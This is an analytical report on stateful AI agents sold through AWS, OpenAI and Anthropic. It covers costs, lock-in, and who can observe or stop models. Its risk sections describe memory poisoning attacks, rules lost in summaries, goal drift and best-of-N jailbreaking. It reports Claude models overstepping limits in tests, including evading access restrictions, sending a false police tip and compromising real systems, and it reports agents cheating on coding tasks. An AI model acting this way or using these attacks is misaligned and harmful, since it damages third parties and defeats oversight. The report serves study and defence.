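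A stateful service removes this repeated traffic between the customer and the service. This doesn't reduce the model's work, because the harness still has to give it the full history at every call. The main way to reduce that work is caching. As a model reads, it calculates intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. If a new call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the chips can reuse the stored results and calculate new ones only for the added text. Stateless APIs can use caching too.

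Amazon (2026) lists a 90% discount on cached input for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock. In the 40-step example, the customer pays full price for the 80,000 new tokens and a tenth of that price for the 1.56 million cached tokens, which is equivalent to paying full price for 80,000 + 156,000 = 236,000 tokens. That is 86% less than without a cache, but nearly three times the price of sending each token once at full price. These figures apply only if the cache stays intact for every call, and they exclude the separate charge for the text the model writes.

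Caching reduces the model's work by a different amount. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the tokens before it. Without a cache, every call repeats the comparisons of the earlier calls, and the total for 40 calls is roughly

(2,000² / 2) × (1² + 2² + … + 40²) ≈ 44 billion comparisons

in each layer of the model that makes them. With a cache the total falls to about 3.2 billion, the same as for reading 80,000 tokens once. What remains is substantial. In the last call the model still compares each of the 2,000 new tokens with the 78,000 before it, and the chips need the stored results for the whole history close at hand.

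Those results take up far more space than the text, so providers usually keep them for only minutes or hours. By Thursday the bicycle shop's cache would almost certainly be gone, so the first call after the pause would have to process the whole history at full price.

Harnesses also save tokens by shortening the history. OpenAI's harness summarises earlier text as a session approaches the context limit, a step engineers call compaction. If a harness replaced the first 40,000 tokens with a 4,000-token summary after step 20, the total for all 40 steps would fall from 1.64 million to 920,000 tokens. The model would lose any detail the summary omitted. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes two further methods. An agent can filter a tool's results with code, so only the relevant part enters the history. It can also hand pieces of a task to subagents, each with its own history.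 Four subagents with ten steps each would send 440,000 tokens, plus whatever the main agent needs to coordinate them.

How a harness shortens the history affects both the agent's results and its cost, because two harnesses can give the same model different text at the same point in a task.

### From the February announcement to Managed Agents

OpenAI and Amazon announced their runtime in February as the Stateful Runtime Environment. On 28 April 2026, the day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, Amazon and OpenAI (2026) launched it as a limited preview under the name Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI. OpenAI presented it again at its developer conference on 29 September, and 凤凰网's Chinese account of the event, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), lists it among the launches.

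The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* treats Managed Agents and the runtime Amazon described in February as one product under two names. Amazon and OpenAI have not said this, and neither their launch announcements nor AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, uses the February name. The Decoder is probably right, because Managed Agents matches Amazon's February description point by point and the companies have announced no other product that does. But Managed Agents may be only a first version, since Wood was still describing the joint harness as an ongoing project in September.

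The product has three main parts. OpenAI's models choose the next step, the Codex harness, which OpenAI developed for its coding agent, runs the loop, and AgentCore supplies the sandboxes by default. AWS says that both the runtime and the model calls stay inside AWS. In the 40-call example, the agent's state and the model would therefore both be on Amazon's side, which is the arrangement Microsoft disputed in March.

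AWS sells two other harnesses on the same cloud. Its own AgentCore harness has been generally available since 17 June 2026 and works with models from any developer. In early December AWS added a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes this product as Anthropic's harness on a service that AWS operates.

### How the services differ

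The main difference between the services is who runs the harness and keeps the session.

| Service | Status in December 2026 | Who runs the harness and keeps the session | Where the agent's code runs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Managed Agents | Public preview | AWS | AgentCore by default | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Public beta | OpenAI | Sandbox from OpenAI, a partner or the customer | OpenAI |
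| Claude Managed Agents, hosted | Beta | Anthropic | Sandbox from Anthropic or the customer | Claude |
| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | Preview | AWS | Customer's AWS account | Claude |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted | Private beta | Customer | Customer's own machines or cloud | Claude |
| AgentCore harness | Generally available | AWS | AgentCore | Any developer's |

OpenAI's Agents API, which it opened to all developers on 10 September, uses the same Codex harness as the service on Bedrock. Customers can choose the sandbox, but OpenAI stores the session, and the United States is currently the only location they can fix for that data. A European hospital could run the agent's code on its own machines, but the record of everything the agent read would still go to OpenAI. The Bedrock version may suit such a customer better if AWS offers it in the right region.

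Claude Managed Agents is available through both the Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock, and the two versions are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that businesses using the platform log in and pay through AWS. According to Anthropic, it processes the data and sets the usage limits on that platform, while AWS does both on Bedrock. In the December product for Bedrock, the agent's tools and code run in the customer's own AWS account, and the customer can set permissions for each agent and each session. Oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese summary of AWS's notice, adds that the preview covers 14 AWS regions and that customers pay only for the models and computing they use.

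Microsoft and Google also have platforms for building agents, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform. Anthropic offers its managed agents on Google Cloud, where it runs the service itself. It also lists Foundry, Agent Platform and Bedrock as places where a customer that hosts its own harness can send its calls to Claude. Such a customer could keep its agents' history, passwords and files on its own machines and buy only the model calls from Microsoft. Anthropic's product shows that this division, which Microsoft wanted for OpenAI's models, is workable.

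### What a customer can take elsewhere

A customer that wants to leave a service may be changing its cloud, its lab or both, and different parts of an agent make each change harder.

An agent's spreadsheets and code are the easiest part to move because they are ordinary files. Entries in long-term memory are also mostly text. Tools move fairly easily if the customer connected them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside software. A conversation history is harder to reuse because it contains tool requests in the format of a particular harness, and some of it may survive only as a summary written for a particular model. Tasks in progress are harder still to move, so the bicycle shop would do better to finish Monday's refund on the old service than to move it between checkpoints.

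Permissions tie a customer mainly to its cloud. IAM rules work only on AWS, so a company with 300 agents would have to rewrite and retest 300 sets of permissions to move to Azure. AWS keeps adding controls. In December it previewed new identities for agents, limits on spending for model use and automatic rule checks, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Customers have good reasons to want these controls, but they would have to rebuild each one they adopt if they left AWS.

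The harness can tie a customer to either a lab or a cloud, depending on who made it. Anthropic's self-hosted version can run on any cloud but calls only Claude. AWS's harness lets customers switch models but keeps them on AWS. A team can export that harness to code, though Caylent's *What Amazon Bedrock AgentCore’s New Capabilities Mean for Your Managed Services Strategy* explains that the exported code still runs on AgentCore. Bedrock Managed Agents ties the customer to both a lab and a cloud, because it uses OpenAI's models and AWS's identities.

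OpenAI's Codex harness is open source, so a business could leave AWS and keep using it, either through the Agents API or by running it itself. The business would still need to replace the managed service's session storage and failure recovery. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a more flexible alternative, a kit for developers to build and run their own agents. The kit works with more than 100 models, according to daily.dev's *OpenAI upgrades its Agents SDK with sandboxing and a new model harness*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* notes that managed services are simpler to deploy but restrict where agents run and how they reach sensitive data.

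Pumpingcode argues in *The Runtime Is the Moat* that the runtime, more than the model, will keep customers from leaving. The argument is strong for permissions, stored sessions and audit records, which accumulate as a company uses the service. It is weaker for the loop, because customers can now read OpenAI's version and host Anthropic's. It also leaves out performance. In a testimonial published by OpenAI, Jack Weissenberger, the technology chief of the software company Ciridae, says its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. OpenAI chose the testimonial and gave no details of the test, so the figure is poor evidence of how much a harness usually matters. Still, a customer that changes harness should expect to test its agents again, even if it keeps the same model.

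Prices and contracts add to the technical ties. Customers can count their use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, or of the Claude Platform on AWS, towards what they have already committed to spend with AWS. A business that still has to meet such a commitment has little reason to pay another supplier for the same agents.

Customers who stay with the same lab and cloud may still have to migrate. OpenAI planned in mid-2026 to close its Assistants API, an earlier service that stored customers' conversations, and urged them to switch to a newer interface, which meant rewriting their software.

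These ties can also make it harder for a lab to withdraw a model for safety reasons. A company that uses AWS's own harness can switch its agents to another lab's model, perhaps with worse results. A company that uses Bedrock Managed Agents or the Agents API can switch only to another OpenAI model. If OpenAI had no suitable replacement, withdrawing the model would stop customers' agents in the middle of their tasks, so OpenAI would face much more pressure to leave it running.

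## What can go wrong when an agent keeps memory and permissions

Any agent can misread an order, obey hostile text in an email or do more than its user asked. If it keeps nothing between sessions, the next session at least starts without the mistake. A stateful agent can save the mistake and rely on it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. Storing memory and permissions adds five hazards to those of an ordinary agent:

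- The agent can store something false and use it later. The bicycle shop's agent might save one customer's claim that the shop refunds worn tyres, and then apply it to everyone. If an attacker plants the false record on purpose, security researchers call it memory poisoning.
- It can keep a permission after the reason for it has gone. If the shop lets its agent choose which account receives a refund during a product recall, and nobody withdraws that right, the agent will still have it a year later.
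- It can lose an instruction when its harness summarises a long history.
- Its behaviour can shift over a long run, because each step builds on what it did before.
- Agents that share a memory can copy one another's errors.

These hazards can also make one another worse. A false memory that refunds should go into a new account is harmless if the agent can't choose the account, but could be expensive if the agent still has its permission from the recall.

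### How small errors add up

Suppose that every step an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, and that the steps don't affect one another. The chance that a single step goes well is 0.999, so the chance that 1,000 steps all go well is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one serious error is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

For a 40-step task like the disputed delivery, the same formula gives a risk of 3.9%. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, a developer would have to cut the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

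The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a stateful agent's steps are connected through what it stores. This can change the result in several ways.

If the harness drops a safety rule halfway through a 1,000-step task, the later steps become riskier. Suppose the chance of a serious error is 0.1% in each of the first 500 steps and 1% in each of the last 500. The chance of at least one serious error is then 1 − (0.999^500 × 0.99^500), or 99.6%.

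A stored mistake can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the agent saves its first serious error, and each later step then has a 1% chance of another. The chance of at least one error is still 63%, because nothing changes until the first one happens. But on average the agent takes 632 of its 1,000 steps at the low rate and 368 at the high rate, which gives

632 × 0.001 + 368 × 0.01 ≈ 4.3 errors,

compared with an average of one error if the steps were independent.

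The 63% can also be too high if errors are connected. Suppose one run in 100 starts with a false memory that causes an error in a tenth of its steps, and the other 99 runs have no errors. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of runs go wrong, with around 100 errors each. If 100 agents read the same memory, they will probably all work well or all fail.

A developer who knows only the average error rate per step can't tell these situations apart, so they have to test complete runs, including runs where several agents share a memory.

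### False and hostile memories

Memory poisoning succeeds only if the agent stores the false record, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately for six models. They gave the models documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with inserted text meant to make an assistant save a made-up fact about its user. The simulated attacker controlled only the document and could not see or edit the assistant's memory.

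The tests used 700 pairs of a document and a false fact. The attacker wanted to influence what the assistant said in 500 of them and what it did with its tools in the other 200. The table covers those 200, which matter more for business agents. The figures for acting on the false fact cover later tasks on a related subject in which the false memory had already reached the model. The last column shows how often models with protective instructions stored the false fact when the attacker had adapted to those instructions.

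| Model | Stored the false fact | Acted on it once retrieved | Stored it despite protective instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% | 4.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false facts, but it acted on most of those that reached it in a relevant task. All six models relied heavily on what was already in memory, so controlling what gets in is especially important. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the three stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks that involved tools, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks. Because a false memory has little effect until a relevant task comes up, it can go unnoticed for a long time.

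The protective instructions in the table came from a program that repeatedly rewrote them to resist attacks. They didn't stop the models from saving what users directly asked them to save. Another defence marks outside text as untrusted. With this defence, GPT-5.5 stored the false fact 1.5% of the time against the adapted attack, while GPT-5.4, from the same developer, stored it 59.5% of the time. A customer that relies on such a defence would need to retest it after every change of model.

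The software around the model also affected how many false facts it stored. GPT-5.5 stored almost every one in a setup modelled on OpenAI's own, but fewer in setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the companies' real web interfaces, and 24 out of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. Since these attacks had already succeeded, the test shows that the weakness exists in real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

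Earlier studies had reported similarly high rates. One attack's developers claimed to have planted false records more than 95% of the time, though *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that they had largely tested it in idealised settings. The objection applies less to *Hidden in Memory*, whose attacker had no direct access to the agent. But the researchers wrote the later tasks themselves, and half of those tasks were on subjects related to the false memory. That share would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

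*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that frequent saving and retrieval help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. A developer could reduce the risk by making the agent save and retrieve less, but the agent would then be less useful. The paper also finds that existing defences against hostile text within a session only partly protect against memory poisoning.

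### Instructions lost in summaries

When a harness summarises an agent's long history, the summary can easily leave out a rule about what the agent must not do, because the agent can continue its task without that rule.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after their history is summarized. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then worked through a series of harmless tasks, and finally received a request that would break the rule. No model broke it when the full history was available. After one summary, the models broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5. In a smaller test with repeated summaries, the violation rate rose to 78% after four rounds.

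The violations fairly clearly came from summaries that left out the rule. An AI judge checked whether each summary still contained it. The models never broke the rule when the summary included it, but did so in 38% of cases when it was missing. Chen also had models continue from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. A company could therefore choose a model that usually follows rules and still see them broken if its harness uses a different model to write the summaries.

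Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one company, such as spending limits and approved regions. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models learn the general norms in training, so they can follow them without a reminder, but training doesn't teach them that a particular bicycle shop refunds only to the original card.

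These rates came from deliberately short summaries, and violations fell to 7% when Chen allowed longer ones. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an even higher rate, but only in four areas of work chosen because they had produced many failures. Agents exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when they had a summary that omitted the limits on that authority, and in none when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits.

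An agent can lose a user's instructions when it summarizes a session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions and found 269 instructions that users had given before a summary. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The paper also cites a test by Wang and colleagues in which instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17% of the time. That test used mostly open-weight models and artificially shortened histories, so the figure from real sessions is a better guide to what businesses should expect.

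Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth about two, although the harness explicitly required summaries to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. But the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why. The agents could recover most of what they needed for the task from their saved files, and for the newer models the timing of the summaries made little difference to their scores. A company that checks only whether its agents finish their work would probably not notice that they had lost some of their instructions.

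A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that a summary restates the agent's situation in a new voice, which can affect what seems settled and how much caution seems necessary. If Monday's history contains "the frame looks damaged, but the photo is unclear", the summary might read "the frame is damaged", and on Thursday the agent would have no reason to check.

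A simple remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and reinsert its exact words after every summary. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and the rules took up only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Rules in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, were also safe, because many harnesses don't summarise that message.

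The remedy needs a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect an understanding that emerged gradually over a conversation. An attacker who pretended to be the operator and announced a change of policy got the agents to break a protected rule in 17% of cases. Labelling the rule as one that only the operator could change reduced this to 10%. The operator's words and the attacker's both appear as text in the same history, so Chen argues that a real change of policy has to reach the agent through a separate channel that an attacker can't imitate.

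### Drift and shared errors

An agent can gradually move away from its goal even if its harness loses nothing. Arike and colleagues showed in 2025 that agents could do this over long runs under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models for the same problem in a simulated stock market, where each agent had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. These agents kept to the goal well, even under pressure. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction.

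This matters for agents that run longer than a model stays on sale. A lab may test a new model thoroughly on fresh tasks and find no drift, but when a customer switches a year-old agent to that model, the new model starts from a history that an older and perhaps weaker model wrote. The same can happen when a strong agent takes over work from a cheaper one.

*Inherited Goal Drift* also notes a risk in agents that never drift. An agent with a harmful or deceptive aim can do less damage if it can't pursue that aim consistently over a long run, so better memory and steadier behaviour would remove a limit that has offered some protection so far.

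*Agent Drift* (2026) explains drift as a feedback loop. An agent's output returns as its input through the history or a shared memory, so one needlessly long answer becomes a model for the next. This explanation is plausible and fits the way weaker agents' histories influenced stronger ones in the stock market test. The paper's suggested remedies include deleting old information and regularly reminding the agent of its normal behaviour. But deleting old information could make the loss of instructions worse. A rule from the first day is among the oldest things in the history, so a harness that deletes by age would need to exempt the rules.

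In a system with several agents, an error in one agent's memory can spread to the others. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with clean memories. Poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards what the attacker wanted. Records that came from other agents or from tools did more harm than records based on what a user had typed. A business that checks only what comes from customers, and trusts what its agents pass to one another, would therefore leave a more harmful source unchecked.

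### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their tasks come from tests and internal work at the labs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

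In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

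Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This is unrelated to persistent memory. An agent with no memory between sessions could have done everything in the report, including sending the false tip.

More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. In cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems while trying to attack fictional ones. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to check them for malware. The package obtained credentials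 there and reached further systems, which shows the damage that standing permissions on an unattended machine can do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the four incidents it covers to a mistake in the test setup. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test system was connected to the open internet. But Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Neither the mistake nor these tendencies depended on stored memory.

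Memory could make such behaviour more frequent, though. An agent that found a way around a restriction could save it as a useful method and repeat it in every later session, and other agents with the same memory could copy it. The incidents don't show that this has happened. Pulipaka and colleagues cite reports by security researchers at Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft that malicious webpages and planted recommendations can corrupt assistants' memories in realistic settings. The known incidents show what agents do when their limits fail, but the evidence that stored state causes harm comes mainly from experiments and security research.

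### Whether a managed service is safer

AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that businesses will run stateful agents anyway, and that most would do it worse on their own. A managed service comes with separate identities for agents, isolated sessions, logs and saved checkpoints. A small team would have to build and maintain these itself, and would probably leave some out.

Chen's tests of software that developers use to build their own agents give some support for this. With LangMem, a memory tool, agents broke the rules in 95% of cases with DeepSeek V4 and 70% with GLM-5.1. They broke them every time with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages. These results show that home-made agents can be unsafe, but Chen didn't run the same test on Bedrock Managed Agents or its competitors, so they don't show that managed agents are safer. In the real sessions that Salle and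 colleagues studied, summaries made by Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, still lost 19% of users' instructions.

Separate identities with narrow permissions are the strongest part of the case. They work even if the agent's memory is false and its instructions are gone, because the check happens outside the model, as with the bicycle shop's $500 limit. They don't protect against actions within the limit, so a poisoned agent could still pay out many refunds of $499. Many instructions are also hard to turn into permissions. A payment system can enforce a maximum amount, but it can't easily enforce "be careful with customers who have complained before". A managed service also doesn't decide when a permission should end, so the customer has to set an expiry date or remember to withdraw it.

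Isolated sessions limit the damage from faulty code but do little against memory poisoning, because long-term memory carries information between sessions. A read-only store protects better against this. If the shop keeps its refund policy in one, a hostile document can't rewrite the policy, though it may still add a false record elsewhere.

Complete logs help only if somebody finds the important entries. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity test records covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company identified only after it found more transcripts in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Few businesses could search on that scale. For a poisoned memory, the most useful information to log would be where each record came from, because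 the shop could then find everything its agents had learned from one hostile document.

Checkpoints let a customer restore an agent to an earlier state, which works well for damaged files and for errors that somebody notices quickly. But a false memory may have no effect for weeks, and every checkpoint saved in the meantime will contain it. The shop would have to restore a checkpoint from before the false record, losing whatever else its agents had learned since, or remove the record and anything based on it by hand. Restoring the agent also can't undo a payment, an email or a false tip to the police that it has already sent.

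Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before they happen. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that monitors its models during tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A managed service could apply similar checks to every customer's agents, which a system that a customer builds itself can't do. But when agents run on a cloud partner's machines, the alert may not go to the lab, which understands the model best.

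## Who can observe, change and stop a model on another company's cloud

A business can buy Claude from Anthropic or from AWS. The model may be the same, but a different company runs it in each case and can read or stop what it does. AWS's *Data protection* describes how this works on Bedrock. In each region (a group of data centres in one area), AWS keeps a separate account for every lab whose models it sells. When a lab delivers a model, AWS copies the model and the software that runs it into the account for that lab. AWS owns and operates the account, and the lab can't enter it, so the lab can't read Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

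### What each company can do

| Action | The lab, on Bedrock | AWS, on Bedrock | The customer, on Bedrock | The lab, when it sells directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and outputs | No access | Staff may read flagged traffic if the lab requires human review | Can read its own | Approved reviewers can read flagged traffic |
| Keep records | Keeps none | Up to 30 days, depending on the model | Chooses how much AWS may keep, and can keep its own logs | At least 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models |
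| Detect misuse | Can build safeguards into what it delivers | Runs automated checks | Can monitor its own staff and agents | Runs automated checks across sessions |
| Suspend an account | Has to go through AWS | Can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock | Can block models and users in its own account | Can suspend the customer itself |
| Update or withdraw a model | Delivers a new version or asks AWS to remove the old one | Installs and removes the copies | Can switch to another model | Can do both itself |
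| Roll back an agent's state | No access | Runs the storage | Can restore a saved state | Runs the storage if it hosts the sessions |
| Report an incident | Knows only what AWS, customers or outsiders tell it | Can report to the authorities | Can report to AWS, the lab or the authorities | Can report what its own monitoring finds |

The lab has little control over suspension and withdrawal because AWS owns the accounts. The contracts between AWS and the labs are private and may entitle a lab to demand either step, but AWS would still have to carry it out. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email customers it suspects of misuse to ask how they use the service, and can suspend them for breaking the rules or not replying.

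AWS also tells customers how long they can count on a model. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists a launch date of 7 April 2026 and an end date no earlier than 7 April 2027. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in that model after four months, it could have shut down the copies on its own service at once, but AWS would have had to shut down those on Bedrock, before the earliest end date it had published.

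Smaller repairs raise the same problem. The safeguards plan that Anthropic outlined in October 2024 included responding quickly to each new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic would patch the weakness or, if that took too long, change the model's standing instructions in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) still lists "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the challenges in that plan. A patch that Anthropic installs on its own servers protects Bedrock's customers only after AWS installs it too.

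Customers can act faster than the lab within their own accounts. AWS publishes a sample rule that blocks every model on Bedrock except those from Anthropic and Amazon, and a customer could write a similar rule to block a single model it no longer trusts.

OpenAI places the memory of stateful agents on AWS inside the customer's environment, where the lab also lacks access. If OpenAI discovered that one of its models had been saving false records, it could warn AWS and the customers, but they would have to find and remove the records themselves.

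Other clouds divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says that when a customer buys Claude through Google's cloud, the retained data stays there, and that customers of Microsoft Foundry set retention separately for each Azure subscription. Under Microsoft's published terms for OpenAI's models on Azure, OpenAI has not had access to customers' prompts, but Microsoft's staff could review suspected abuse. On the Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic handles retained data as it would in a direct sale.

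Anthropic may still receive some information about requests made through Bedrock. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reported in June 2026 that AWS had authorised itself to share metadata with Anthropic from requests sent to certain Anthropic products, such as Claude Code. The metadata might show which product sent a request, but not what the user asked.

### Zero retention and misuse across many sessions

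AWS's *Data retention* describes a scale of settings that let Bedrock customers choose how much data AWS may keep. At the strictest setting, AWS stores nothing. At the next, each model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep data for safety checks. At a third, "aws_review", AWS may keep the data and its staff may read it.

Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock refuses requests from a customer whose setting is stricter. A hospital that has chosen zero retention therefore can't send patient records to Claude Fable 5 by accident. It could allow review for one project and keep zero retention for all others. It would have to make this choice separately in every AWS region it used.

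The strictest setting also disables stored responses and background tasks. Turning off stored responses alone gives less protection, because AWS may still hold the customer's data for a safety review, in a form the customer can't retrieve.

Anthropic and AWS want to keep data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

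1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of the attacker's. A single flag is very weak evidence of an attack, because there are far more ordinary customers than attackers. But over 300 requests, an ordinary customer collects 3 flags on average and the attacker 15. If the provider investigates every account with at least 10 flags, and requests are flagged independently, it will catch about 93% of such attackers while investigating only about 0.1% of ordinary customers.

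The provider could do this much by counting flags and deleting the text, but then an investigator couldn't check whether the flags were right. A spying or extortion campaign may also consist of requests that look harmless individually, so someone has to read them together to recognize it.

For nearly all of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and OpenAI's customers can apply for zero retention. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Keeping only flagged traffic intrudes much less on customers, but it discards the evidence of a campaign if none of the individual requests are flagged.

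These rules changed several times in 2026. In April, AWS still promised that its misuse checks were fully automated and no person read prompts or outputs. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its "Covered Models", whose abilities it considers unusually dangerous if misused. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. For all earlier models, this data had stayed inside AWS.

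The change removed one of the main reasons for using Bedrock. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that regulated companies and European organisations had chosen the service because model providers never saw their data. It described Bedrock without that guarantee as Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

By October, AWS had reversed the arrangement and was doing the reviewing itself, sharing no content with labs. The setting that permits sharing still exists, but AWS describes it as a legacy mode with no effect today. Customers that never changed the setting still permit sharing, so AWS could start using that permission if it changed its policy again.

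Anthropic responded to the complaints in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which Anthropic's automated checks examine a rolling window of traffic that the customer stores in its own cloud account and encrypts with its own keys. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

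This design suits a bank whose access keys have been stolen. The bank is the victim, so it has a strong reason to act on an alert, and its staff already have clearance to read the records. The design is a poor defence against a dishonest customer, who would receive the alerts about its own misuse. Anthropic limits that risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations and still running its real-time classifiers on all traffic. But it hasn't explained how it would link the parts of an attack spread across several customers if each holds its own records. An attacker could also split the work between Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry, so that each provider saw only part of it.

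Eligible customers get zero retention for Fable models while they wait for the new system. AWS lists 31 December 2026 as the end of this period. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exemption applies to customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it in response to misuse. Anthropic introduced retention in June, saying it was necessary for detecting serious attacks, but within three months the company was waiving the requirement for some of its largest customers. Commercial pressure probably explains much of the change.

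There is some evidence that the real-time safeguards work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none that used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference to the extra safeguards on those two models. But both were available in their current form for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic can't search the prompts that stay inside Bedrock, so it might have missed some cases.

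### How clouds handle the most restricted models

The labs sell a few models only to customers they have approved. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* describes the model as Anthropic's most capable for cybersecurity and life sciences, and says access is limited because the same skills can be used for attack or defence. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, on the same limited terms. A customer that gets Mythos 5 on Bedrock accepts both AWS's terms and a separate licence for the model.

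OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically to find and test weaknesses in software (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Daybreak Red first became available on Bedrock in August with GPT-5.6 Cyber, and OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber on 1 December.

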